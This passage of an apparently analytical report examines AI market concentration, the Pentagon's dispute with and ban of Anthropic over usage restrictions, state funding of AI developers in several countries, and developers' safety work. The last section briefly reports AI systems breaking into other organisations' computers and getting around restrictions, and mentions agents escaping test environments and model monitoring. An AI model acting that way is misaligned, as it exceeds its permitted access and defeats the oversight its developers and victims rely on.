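The first figure gives every model equal weight, so a developer that releases five little-used models counts five times as much as one that releases a single model with hundreds of millions of users. With 164 models, the 2025 sample also includes many developers well behind the leaders.

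The usage figure comes from OpenRouter, a service that lets programmers send requests to many companies' models. It leaves out people who use ChatGPT directly and businesses that buy directly from a developer. Chinese models that anyone can download accounted for about 66 percent of activity on OpenRouter, which is not typical of American consumers. If Frazier's estimate of OpenAI's share is right, the consumer market is far more concentrated than usage on OpenRouter.

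Cloud revenue is a proxy for computing power, which is harder to observe. A cloud company may earn much of its revenue from ordinary business software, while a developer with its own data centres may not appear in the figures. The usage and cloud figures are minimums because Akimitsu does not square the combined share of the smallest firms.

Akimitsu finds much higher concentration by country than by developer. The index based on developers' nationalities rose from 2,977 in 2023 to 5,539 in 2026, while the index for individual developers stayed near 500. The 2026 figure is based on only 23 models, but the Chinese and American shares for 2025 (48 and 41 percent) already give an index of about 4,040. Frontier development has therefore become concentrated in two rival states without an obvious fall in the number of developers. Akimitsu does not test whether military rivalry caused this.

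The most concentrated markets are those that supply AI developers. The concentration index is 4,174 for the fast memory in AI chips, 8,100 for advanced chip packaging and 10,000 for the machines that print the most advanced circuits. One company supplies about 86 percent of AI accelerators, the chips that train and run models. A government or supplier could change the number of developers more easily by deciding who gets these chips than a government could by buying finished models.

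### From four contracts to one supplier

In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The office wanted the companies to develop AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, for military and administrative work. It called this a "commercial-first approach", meaning that the military would adapt products from private companies.

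Four AI developers had contracts of the same size, but by early 2026 the military's classified systems depended on Anthropic's Claude alone. American defence and intelligence agencies had been using Claude since 2024, and Anthropic had passed an 18-month review to obtain clearance for top-secret work. The company also offered Claude Gov, a version for national security agencies.

The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic began in autumn 2025, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon wanted to add Claude to GenAI.mil, its platform for general military use, and told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of the model. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

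Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on 24 February 2026. He called the company's concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He said that if Anthropic did not give way within three days, the Pentagon would label it a supply chain risk, or he might make it supply Claude without the restrictions under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry for national defence.

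Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, including non-military work. The Pentagon made its formal designations in early March and gave its own offices 180 days to remove Claude.

### Two accounts of the restrictions

In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei argued that current AI is too unreliable to select and attack targets without human involvement. He did not rule out such weapons permanently and offered to work with the Pentagon to make the systems more reliable. On surveillance, he argued that AI could combine movement records, browsing histories and other legally purchased data into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He said the restrictions on these two uses had never, to his knowledge, held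 up the military's use of Claude.

The Pentagon holds that elected leaders and military commanders decide how to use lawful weapons, and that a supplier should have no veto. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said in an interview quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) that Anthropic's terms prohibited battlefield management and weapons development. He argued that most companies in the military supply chain could not use Claude for their work because they develop weapons.

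The limits in the court record were narrower. Anthropic's rules for military users already allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence, and the company had agreed to drop most of the remaining restrictions. Michael may have been referring partly to the commercial version of Claude, which has stricter rules and which some contractors use.

The two sides also disagreed about whether Anthropic could disable Claude during an operation. The Pentagon's original risk assessment relied on the claim that Anthropic had hidden access to models in military systems. The government later backed away from this claim, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic had no such access. Anthropic also could not see how the Pentagon used Claude Gov, so it could enforce its restrictions only through the contract.

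A more plausible concern was that Anthropic might train a future version of Claude to refuse tasks the military considered essential. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, defends the Pentagon on similar grounds, arguing that a supplier creates uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful military uses of an essential product. That is a good reason to have a second supplier, but a weaker reason to stop contractors from using Claude for unrelated work.

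### Why two courts disagreed

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two laws, so the company challenged the designations in two courts. In August 2026 Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had illegally punished the company for its criticism and had denied it a fair procedure. The law in her case covers sabotage or subversion by an "adversary", and she found no evidence that Anthropic planned either.

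Lin also thought the government's behaviour did not fit its stated fear. Invoking the Defense Production Act would have implied that Claude was essential to national security. The Pentagon continued to negotiate with Anthropic after announcing the ban, and the government was still discussing sensitive work with the company's newer model, Mythos.

In September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) explains that the second law covers the risk that "any person" might "manipulate" a product. The majority held that training restrictions into Claude was manipulation, whatever Anthropic's motives. It also concluded that the ban resulted from the company's refusal to accept the contract term rather than from its public advocacy.

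Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, warning that the government could now designate any contractor that enforced a contractual limit the government disliked. National Law Review adds that the ruling could cover a software company simply because it can cut off customers who do not pay.

The ruling matters for safety investment because developers routinely train their models to refuse dangerous requests. On the majority's reading, that training could expose a developer to a ban even if it acted in good faith. Even if the Pentagon doesn't use this power against every developer, the possibility of a ban gives developers a reason to check whether a safeguard might annoy a military customer. Nobody yet knows how many have done so.

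War also affected the litigation. In April the appeals court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. According to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the judges weighed "relatively contained" financial harm to one company against court interference in military purchasing during an active conflict.

In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request in November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

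### The move to eight suppliers

In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements to use AI from eight companies on its classified networks: Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Oracle, Reflection and SpaceX. The Los Angeles Times article *Google, Nvidia and other tech titans sign AI deal with the Pentagon* reports that some of the companies had active contracts and others were still waiting for formal ones. The Pentagon did not disclose how much it would pay each company.

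Michael said the department wanted more suppliers after its dispute with Anthropic. He later said, in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), that relying on one model had been a mistake because any developer might fall behind its competitors. That reason would have applied even without the dispute. States that kept several arms suppliers in case one design failed reasoned similarly.

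Michael said the Pentagon had moved about 90 percent of its classified work away from Anthropic by September. Maven, the military's main AI system for intelligence and command, had switched months earlier. He claimed its users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok faster than either. Michael was defending his own decision, so his claims are weak evidence about how well the replacements worked.

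The Pentagon still considered Anthropic a supply chain risk in late November. By then it had renamed the CDAO the Super Intelligence Office, but existing programmes and partnerships continued. *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the office's new website lists only two officials and that spokespeople would not say who runs Maven. Outsiders will therefore find it harder to learn who decides which models the military uses.

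### Did the Pentagon spread its purchases?

The military now has more potential suppliers for classified work, but the number of agreements does not show how much it buys from each. In 2025, the Pentagon signed contracts with four developers and then depended on one. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a measure of market concentration, was 10,000 when Claude was the only model. It would be 1,250 if eight companies had equal shares, but about 5,030 if OpenAI had 70 percent and the other seven divided the rest equally.

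Several of the eight companies also provide different services. A cloud company may host another developer's model, so agreements with both give the Pentagon less choice than agreements with two developers of competing models. The Los Angeles Times reports that Nvidia's agreement covers its Nemotron models rather than its chips, so Nvidia counts as a possible source of models. A better measure would be the share of military requests that each model answers, but the Pentagon does not publish this.

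Having more suppliers made it easier for the Pentagon to reject Anthropic's restrictions. A sole supplier can hold out for its terms, but Hegseth could point to other companies that had raised no objection. Less concentration among military suppliers thus weakened one developer's safeguards. The mechanism differs from the one in Gan's model, where extra developers reduce safety by racing harder.

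The Pentagon may still accept some limits. Michael told CNBC that guardrails were negotiable and that companies had different views about them. A source told the Los Angeles Times that Nvidia's agreement requires the military to use its models consistently with civil liberties and constitutional rights. OpenAI says its contracts exclude high-stakes automated decisions, in addition to the limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons described earlier. Broadband Breakfast quotes OpenAI as saying that developers should help inform military decisions but not make them alone. OpenAI may therefore have accepted more government control over how its limits apply, so the two companies' limits may not offer the same protection despite their similar wording.

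### How much leverage the contracts give

Anthropic's 2025 contract was worth at most $200 million over two years, or $100 million a year. That is about 0.7 percent of the $14 billion in annualised revenue the company announced in February 2026, at the peak of the dispute. A contract of the same size would have provided less than 0.5 percent of revenue for OpenAI, which reported annualised revenue of more than $20 billion for 2025.

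Amodei says that Anthropic gave up "several hundred million dollars" in revenue by refusing to serve companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party. A developer that can afford that loss can also do without the Pentagon's direct payments.

Bans that reach other customers provide much more leverage. Anthropic presented evidence that the designation might cost it hundreds of millions or billions of dollars in cancelled contracts. A loss of $2 billion would be ten times the ceiling of the original contract. Contractors may also stop using Claude altogether because they cannot easily separate their military work from the rest. National Law Review gives the example of an accounting tool that runs on Claude and indirectly supports a military project.

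Hegseth's broadest threat would have forbidden contractors to do any business with Anthropic. Many large technology companies sell to the Pentagon, including cloud companies that frontier developers depend on for computing power. Judge Lin ruled this wider ban illegal. Amodei had already told customers in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026) that the formal designation applied only to their direct work on military contracts.

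The appeals court doubted that the designation had seriously harmed Anthropic's reputation, noting that the company's reported valuation had since passed $900 billion. However, it is unknown what the valuation would have been without the ban.

The same contract would matter much more to a small developer. Reflection had not released a model when it joined the May agreements, and $100 million a year might pay for much of such a company's research. The Pentagon could therefore more easily help a new developer enter the market than drive out an established one. An award also shows private investors that a company has passed a demanding customer's checks, which may be worth more to the company than the payments.

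### Mergers involving AI companies

In February 2026 Elon Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, bought his AI company, xAI. Musk's main stated reason was to build data centres in space, where they could run on solar power. SpaceX had no frontier model of its own, so the merger did not reduce the number of frontier developers.

The merger placed a frontier developer inside a major military contractor. But xAI already had its own Pentagon contract, so it did not need SpaceX to win military business. SpaceX appears on the May list in place of xAI, which was on the 2025 list, so the military neither gained nor lost a supplier. Military customers may make the combined company more valuable, but Musk cited computing power as the reason for the merger.

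SpaceX later bought Cursor, a coding tool that gives programmers access to models from several developers. OpenAI then said in an August 2026 post, *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, that it intended to end Cursor's access to OpenAI's models. Programmers could lose some choice even though the number of developers stays the same. SpaceX gains a way to offer Grok to paying programmers, which is a sufficient commercial reason for the purchase.

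Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, a website where developers share open models, raises a similar problem. The Next Web reported in September 2026 that Nvidia would pay $12.93 billion and had promised to keep the site open. Nvidia dominates the market for AI chips and also develops models. It could use Hugging Face to favour its own products, or it could attract more developers to its chips by keeping the site useful to everyone.

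Antitrust officials cannot judge these deals from the Herfindahl-Hirschman index alone, because the main danger is foreclosure, in which a company denies its rivals something they need. If Nvidia limited access to Hugging Face, for example, a small developer might struggle to reach users even though no competing developer had disappeared. US merger rules allow officials to oppose a deal for this reason, but officials need evidence of how the buyer is likely to behave.

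An acquiring company could argue that its size helps the United States compete with China, which might make officials more lenient. That argument would not be evidence that military rivalry motivated the purchase. The three deals also differ from the defence mergers after 1993, when the Pentagon told companies to expect fewer orders. The Pentagon is now buying more AI and says it wants more suppliers.

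### The Genesis Mission and other federal support

Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025. The Energy Department is to connect its supercomputers and scientific data with AI models to speed up research in fields such as energy, materials and biotechnology. The order compares the mission's urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project, but it does not merge developers or put them under state control.

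In December 2025 the department announced agreements with 24 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The mission therefore supports competing developers, but it may still strengthen the largest ones, which have the staff and computing power to use government data. The effect depends on whether the department shares the data and results widely or only with its partners.

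The federal government has also bought shares in companies that supply the AI industry. In August 2025 it agreed to buy about 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel, paying mostly with grants it had already promised. A month earlier the Pentagon had agreed to become the largest shareholder in MP Materials, which mines and processes rare earths. These purchases create or protect national champions in chips and minerals. They could help AI developers remain separate companies by giving them more sources of supply.

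Government help with power and land more clearly favours large developers. Akimitsu reports that a typical new power plant waits about five years to connect to the American grid, and that new transmission lines can take four to eight years to build. In July 2025 the Energy Department selected four federal sites where companies could build AI data centres and power plants. Faster permission helps any developer that needs electricity, but only a few can afford a data centre on that scale. Smaller developers would gain more if the government required the data centres' owners to rent out some of the computing power.

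### Does talk of a race protect large firms?

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, argues that American AI firms benefit from presenting their business as part of a race with China because they can then ask for public money and describe regulation as a threat to the nation. A government may also decide that a company is too important to national security to let fail.

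According to the institute, industry used this argument against a federal data protection law, a 2022 antitrust reform package and an AI accountability bill. It then began to use the race to seek government help too. OpenAI, for example, presented wider rights to train AI on copyrighted material as a matter of national security, and threatened to move abroad if the government did not support it enough. Support for the industry grew under President Biden with some conditions, many of which the Trump administration then removed.

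This is good evidence of how companies argue but weaker evidence that the argument works, because bills fail in Congress for many reasons. Security policy has also hurt some large firms. The institute acknowledges that export controls closed a large market to Nvidia and angered Oracle. More recently, the ban on Anthropic hurt a company whose chief executive had called for faster American progress to keep authoritarian states from dominating military AI.

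Some of the security needs are real. In 2024, China produced nearly all of the world's gallium, a metal used in some chips, and banned its export to the United States. Akimitsu shows that the danger is losing the metal rather than paying more for it. If gallium made up 0.1 percent of a chip's cost, doubling its price would raise that cost by only 0.1 percent, but a factory with no gallium could not make the chip. Private companies have little reason to pay for spare capacity that only a conflict would make useful, so there is a case for funding it publicly.

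Training frontier models also requires more computing power than most companies can afford, whatever governments say about China. But this does not justify exempting large developers from safety or competition rules. A government could help a company build a data centre and still require it to test its models, report accidents or share the facility with competitors. The AI Now Institute's criticism applies best to support without such conditions, because taxpayers then pay part of the cost while the company still decides how much to spend on safety.

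## State support for AI developers in China, Europe and elsewhere

China relies more on public money for AI than the United States does, but it funds several competing developers instead of merging them. Bego cites estimates that the Chinese government supplied about $56 billion of the $98 billion invested in AI there in 2025. Governments in Europe, the Gulf and South Korea also want AI developers of their own, largely because they fear depending on American or Chinese suppliers.

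### How China supports its developers

Much of the Chinese money flows through government guidance funds, which combine public and private capital to invest in industries the state wants to expand. Wang, in *Why China’s AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*, puts their total commitments at 7.7 trillion yuan ($1.1 trillion). In January 2025, days after the United States tightened its controls on chip exports, two ministries created a national AI fund of 60 billion yuan ($8.2 billion). The timing suggests a response to American policy, although officials had probably started planning the fund earlier.

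China's national AI fund has invested in competing companies. It reportedly joined a $3.5 billion investment in Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, and had already invested in DeepSeek, according to *‘키미 K3 흥행’ 중국 문샷AI, 투자금 5조원 끌어모았다* (민, 2026). *Kuaishou’s Kling AI brings in China AI fund with RMB1.4 billion investment* (TechNode, 2026) reports that the fund has also agreed to invest in Kling, a video-generation business. An official praised the fund's investments in October 2026 but did not name them or give their amounts, according to *中网投、中移动链长基金、国智投的 AI 项目投资统计* (Sina, 2026), so outsiders can't tell whether one developer gets most of the money.

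State investors do not always gain control. DeepSeek refused outside capital until it needed more money for computing power, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese filing implies DeepSeek valuation of around $67b* (2026). In May 2026 the state's main semiconductor fund, which had not publicly backed any other developer of large language models, was in talks to lead DeepSeek's first funding round, according to a report relayed in Meta.mk's *Вредноста на „ДипСик“ е проценета на 45 милијарди долари*. A month later, Jiang (2026) reported in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* that the founder, Liang Wenfeng, would lead the round himself and keep control. Powerful state institutions still took part in the round, which raised nearly $16 billion, according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*. The government can also influence DeepSeek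 through regulation and access to chips, so a small state shareholding does not make the company independent.

Local governments support still more companies. Wang explains that managers of national funds usually leave investment decisions to regional bodies or private investors. Cities also have their own funds. Macao News' *Guangzhou launches 20-billion yuan fund to become global AI leader* describes one in which the city and its districts may provide up to 8 billion yuan, or 40 percent, and must attract the rest. Each city wants successful local firms, so several may fund similar companies that a single national planner would merge.

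China has tried choosing lead firms too. In 2017 the science ministry assigned fields of AI to large companies, with autonomous driving going to Baidu, medical imaging to Tencent and speech to iFlytek. The list grew to 15 companies by 2019, and each was supposed to build a platform that smaller firms could use. The list did not determine who would lead in language models, since DeepSeek and Moonshot did not exist until 2023. In 2026 seven ministries instead invited companies to compete for 24 innovation tasks. Min reports that the ministries would give more weight to technical ability and commercial prospects than to a company's size or number of patents.

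The state also tries to keep companies and researchers in China. In January 2026 the commerce ministry began examining Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI agent developer that had moved from China to Singapore. In early 2025 the press reported that officials had advised leading AI researchers and executives not to visit the United States, and that DeepSeek's parent company was holding some employees' passports. These limits protect Chinese developers from losing staff and technology to foreign rivals. They also make it harder for a struggling company to find a foreign buyer, and for researchers to discuss safety with colleagues abroad.

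### Who sells AI to the Chinese military

Under its policy of military-civil fusion, China wants civilian companies and universities to help modernise the People's Liberation Army (PLA). One aim is to make state-owned arms companies compete with newer suppliers. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) tested how far this has gone using 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024.

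In all, 1,560 organisations won at least one contract. McFaul and colleagues studied the 338 that won two or more, and found that almost three-quarters were companies that reported no state ownership. These companies won 764 contracts, more than state-owned companies or research institutions did, but state-owned companies won much larger contracts.

| Type of supplier | Value of contracts | Share of value | Average contract |
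|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned companies | $242.9 million | 63% | $747,000 |
| Companies reporting no state ownership | $100.8 million | 26% | $170,000 |
| Research institutions | $43.4 million | 11% | $161,000 |

Counting suppliers can therefore make the market look more open than counting money does. An earlier study by CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that also published McFaul and colleagues' work, found that most of 273 suppliers of AI equipment to the PLA were private companies founded after 2010. CSET also found 119 military AI contracts spread across 102 suppliers. Neither count shows which suppliers won the most valuable work.

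The market is very fragmented by number of contracts. The Chinese Academy of Sciences won the most, with 92, or about 3.2 percent, so the Herfindahl-Hirschman index must be below about 325. The index would be higher if calculated by value, or for a single product such as drones.

The notices also leave out secret contracts, which probably favour established arms companies. About a quarter of the notices give no price. McFaul and colleagues say it is unclear whether military-civil fusion caused the newer companies' success, because there is no way to compare it with what would have happened without the policy.

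The published contracts are too small to decide which frontier developers survive. Those with listed prices total $535.5 million over two years, about 3 percent of what DeepSeek raised in one funding round. Many suppliers sell drones, sensors or software for specific tasks and do not train frontier models. The PLA's requests for bids mostly have small budgets and often set deadlines of three to six months, according to CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List*. Such deadlines suit experiments and small commercial suppliers, but leave little time for safety tests if prototypes go straight into use.

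Militaries may also use a model without paying its developer. Bego notes that DeepSeek's models already support some of the PLA's experiments with autonomous drones. DeepSeek publishes its models for anyone to download, so the PLA can adapt them without a contract. DeepSeek therefore could not restrict military use through contract terms, as Anthropic tried to, even if the Chinese government allowed it.

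### Export controls and Chinese developers

American export controls have limited Chinese developers' access to the most advanced AI chips since October 2022. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) explains that the shortage makes them choose between improving their models now and preparing for further sanctions. Preparation includes adapting software to Chinese chips, which takes engineers away from other work. DeepSeek says it optimised its V4 model to answer users' requests on Huawei chips. Huawei has overtaken Nvidia in China's AI chip market, according to Meta.mk, but Chinese processors remain at least two generations behind American ones.

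The shortage of chips has also encouraged developers to use computing power more efficiently and to release models openly. Open release lets a company reach users without running the model for all of them, and lets other developers build on its work. This can help small companies stay in business while scarce chips favour those with large data centres, such as Alibaba and Tencent.

Some developers no longer try to build the largest models. In early 2025 the start-up 01.AI stopped training its biggest models, and its competitor Baichuan concentrated on medicine. Both faced high training costs and competition from cheap open models, so they had commercial reasons to change strategy even without export controls.

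Wang reports that about 80,000 Chinese AI companies have dissolved or deregistered in two years. This is weak evidence of consolidation among frontier developers, because few of those companies could have afforded to train a frontier model. The government counts only about 6,600 AI companies, according to Caixin's *工信部：600亿元国家AI基金投出一批项目 人工智能企业超6600家* (2026), so the larger figure is probably based on a much broader definition.

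American policy has had a clearer effect on who funds Chinese AI than on the number of developers. Wang finds that deals with foreign investors fell from 54.8 percent of Chinese venture capital in 2018 to about 20 percent in 2023. In 2024, state-owned capital made up 82 percent of new contributions to venture funds. American limits on investment in Chinese AI contributed to the decline in foreign money, but most of the decline came before President Biden announced the limits in August 2023. China's own restrictions on technology companies and private finance also drove investors away.

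State money then replaced some of the lost foreign capital. Chinese AI companies raised more than 300 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025, according to Yicai Global's *China’s AI Funding Exceeds 2025 Total in First Half* (2026). The controls may have pushed some developers out of the market, but the state's response helped others stay in it. The net effect is unknown because the controls affected all Chinese developers at once, leaving no similar unaffected group for comparison.

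### What China requires of its developers

Chinese rules in force since August 2023 require many public AI services to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before release. Technical guidance from 2024 tells companies to test at least 1,000 answers, of which at least 90 percent must be acceptable. The tests cover discrimination, privacy, commercial secrets and whether answers challenge the political system. A company could therefore spend a lot on compliance while doing little to prevent loss of control over its AI systems.

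The rules do not apply to models that a company has not offered to the public in China. The government therefore has less formal control over risks inside a developer, such as an AI agent escaping from a test environment. A national framework published in September 2025 mentions loss of control, but it is not binding. In December 2024, DeepSeek and other Chinese companies signed voluntary commitments to test their models for dangers and set up safety teams, but the commitments set no minimum budget.

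In a September 2025 paper in *Nature*, DeepSeek's researchers rated the safety of the R1 model as moderate by itself and better with a separate filter. Anyone who downloads R1 can run it without that filter. Releasing models openly helps Chinese developers cope with scarce chips, but users can remove safeguards, so part of the safety work falls to them, including foreign companies and armies.

### Mistral, Helsing and European mergers

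The French company Mistral is Europe's best-known developer of large language models. In September 2025 the Dutch company ASML, which makes chipmaking machines, invested €1.3 billion in Mistral and became its largest shareholder, with about 11 percent. Bego notes that ASML cited European strategic autonomy, meaning less dependence on foreign powers. France's public investment bank and several American investors own smaller stakes in Mistral. In January 2026 the French armed forces ministry announced an agreement that gives its forces access to Mistral's models.

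Mistral is therefore a national champion that depends mainly on private money. French military orders help it, but it also sells to businesses across Europe. Buying from Mistral reduces European dependence on the United States but does not end it, because Mistral has American shareholders and uses Nvidia chips.

The German company Helsing is more closely tied to military demand. It makes software for drones and fighter aircraft, and increasingly the drones themselves. In 2025 it raised €600 million in a round led by Spotify founder Daniel Ek's investment company. The Swedish arms maker Saab owns a minority stake. Germany has kept two suppliers in the market by ordering attack drones from both Helsing and a newer competitor, Stark. Helsing does not train frontier models, so its growth increases competition among weapons makers more than among frontier AI developers.

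Helsing's co-founder Torsten Reil argues that Europe needs its own systems partly so that it can decide how much autonomy weapons should have. A domestic supplier gives a government more say over safeguards, which it may use to demand either stronger or weaker ones.

European politicians also disagree about whether their companies need to merge to compete with American and Chinese ones. Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness argued that merger rules should give more weight to innovation, security and resilience. The European Commission began reviewing its merger guidelines in 2025 and asked for views on scale and defence. Supporters of looser rules say that national markets are too small to fund expensive research. Opponents fear higher prices and less innovation. A security exception could also let almost any large company describe its merger as strategic.

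Looser merger rules alone would do little for frontier AI in Europe, which has few frontier developers to merge. By 2024, Germany's Aleph Alpha had shifted from building general language models to helping companies and governments use AI. A merger could combine staff and customers, but Mistral would still need far more computing power to match the largest American developers. Britain's aircraft mergers had a similar limit, since they reduced duplication without creating new customers. Joint European orders for computing power or AI services would address the problem more directly and could keep several suppliers in business.

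### The military exclusion in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act does not apply to AI systems that organisations sell or use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A Helsing system that only guides weapons is therefore exempt, even though Helsing is a private company. National law and the laws of war still apply.

The word "exclusively" means that the law still covers a general model that Mistral sells to both the army and civilian businesses. If the model is powerful enough to count as a systemic risk, Mistral must test it, reduce serious dangers, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. Mistral could then adapt the model into a system for military use only, which would be exempt. If the police later used that system, the law would apply again.

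Military buyers of such a system would still benefit from the safety work on the original model, but that work might miss dangers created by the military adaptation, such as the system selecting the wrong target. The exclusion would matter more if a government paid for a single national project to build a separate frontier model only for its armed forces, because that project could avoid rules that its civilian competitors had to follow.

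### The United Arab Emirates and South Korea

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) uses state wealth to support developers at home and abroad. A government research institute makes the Falcon models, and the technology company G42 has close ties to the ruling family. The country's national security adviser chairs both G42 and MGX, a state-backed fund that has invested in OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic. The UAE thus helps fund competition among American developers. At home, counting state-backed developers as separate rivals would overstate how independent they are.

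Rivalry between the United States and China has limited the UAE's choices. G42 agreed to reduce its ties to China before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024, and the UAE's large new data centres depend on American chips that need export licences. The US government can therefore slow a foreign developer by withholding chips, even if it owns no stake in the developer. Bego adds that the war in Iran has raised doubts about whether Gulf states will keep financing AI on the same scale.

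South Korea is supporting AI developers through an elimination contest. In August 2025 its science ministry chose five teams, led by Naver, SK Telecom, LG, NC AI and Upstage, to build Korean language models with state help such as access to computing power. It planned to assess them regularly and keep only two by 2027. In January 2026 the ministry dropped NC AI and Naver, partly because Naver had used a component of a Chinese model, and then reopened one place to new applicants.

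If the five teams shared state support equally, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of that support would be 2,000, and it would rise to 5,000 with two teams. The programme therefore aims to consolidate state support. But eliminated companies can continue with their own money, and Naver has a large business to pay for AI development. The contest also gives teams a reason to favour whatever the judges measure. If the judges assess performance and national independence more carefully than safety, teams have reason to prioritise them over safety too.

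Military rivalry affects South Korea's arms industry more than it affects the country's language models. According to Bego, tension with North Korea keeps the country ready for war, and the government has brought large corporations and technology companies into military production. These companies first supplied South Korea's own forces and later became major exporters. The language-model programme is aimed more at economic independence from American and Chinese AI.

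### Will more countries compete?

In her April 2026 paper, Bego argues that governments may increasingly treat AI development as a matter of national security, and that more countries may become serious competitors. She expects governments to pay a "sovereignty premium" by choosing a trusted domestic supplier even if a foreign product is cheaper or better. She also suggests that a fall in AI share prices could move investment from expensive frontier models to cheaper open ones, which would help countries that are behind.

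The cases strongly support the first half of her argument. French forces are adopting a French model, ASML cited autonomy when it invested in Mistral, and South Korea penalised a company for using a Chinese component. Whether the second half holds depends on the part of the industry. Helsing and Korean arms exporters show that smaller countries can compete in military applications, where experience with real weapons and close work with soldiers can matter more than the size of a data centre.

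Frontier AI development is still much less multipolar. According to Bego, American companies attracted 75 percent of the world's venture investment in AI in 2025, compared with 6 percent for the EU. The United States also had about 75 percent of the computing power in the largest AI clusters, and China had 15 percent. Even DeepSeek, once the best example of reaching the frontier cheaply, has since sought billions of dollars from outside investors to pay for computing power.

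Concentration within a country can nevertheless rise while the number of developers worldwide also rises. Suppose one country has the world's only four developers, each with a quarter of the market. Its national index and the world index are both 2,500. Mergers then leave it with two developers that each have 30 percent of the world market, while three other countries support one champion each, with 20, 10 and 10 percent. The first country's national index doubles to 5,000, but the world now has five developers instead of four, and its index falls slightly to 2,400.

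The effect on safety depends on whether the new champions can win. In Gan's model, adding an equally capable developer makes the others race harder. But a company that adapts older AI models for its own government puts little pressure on the leaders to cut their testing. It could still cause an accident, and officials in Washington or Beijing might mistake it for a serious competitor. DeepSeek and Moonshot put more pressure on American developers than Mistral or the Korean teams do, because their models come closer to the best American ones.

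## Safety work at AI developers since 2025

In 2025 and early 2026, several of the largest AI developers weakened their promises to pause dangerous work. Some then paused anyway, mostly after their own AI systems broke into other organisations' computers or got around restrictions. Company leaders cite authoritarian states as a reason not to stop for long. In their written policies, the companies mostly blame other developers, without saying which country those developers are in.

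### What outsiders can measure

Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Anthropic is moving more than 100 people to safety work. The number is hard to interpret without knowing how many people already worked on safety or how fast the rest of the company is growing. In a company of 5,000, 100 people would be 2 percent of the staff.

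The most concrete figure for computing power comes from OpenAI. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company's new system for monitoring its models has an overhead of about 20 percent. If every 100 units of work need another 20 for monitoring, monitoring takes a sixth of the total. This share covers only the work OpenAI monitors and excludes safety research, so it can't be compared with the 5 percent of computing power that developers in Gan's model devote to safety research.

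There is less evidence on testing time, and it is older. In 2025 The Decoder mentioned reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4, which fits Miles Brundage's account of outside testing. Published research is also hard to use as a measure, because companies may withhold findings that would help competitors, and one paper can represent a week's work or two years'. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that safety benchmarks and company policies on responsible AI are spreading, but unevenly and more slowly than AI itself.

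The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) compares nine AI developers. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks, especially from AI. It asked seven experts to grade the companies on 37 indicators, using public documents and a company survey. Scores run from 0 to 4.3.

| Developer | Grade, July 2026 | Score | Grade, winter 2025 | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
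| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | No |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | D | No |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | Not rated | No |

Four of the eight companies graded both times did worse than in winter, three stayed the same and only Meta improved. The weakest area was existential safety, which covers plans and research for keeping very advanced AI under control. No company got higher than a D+ for it.

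The grades reflect disclosure as well as safety work. The five companies that answered the survey received the five highest scores. Careful companies may be more willing to answer, but the index also gives credit for answering, and reviewers cannot reward work they do not know about. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, before that summer's incidents. One of the seven experts, Robert Trager, co-wrote several of the race models described earlier, so the index is not fully independent of that research.

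### Two policies that depend on competitors

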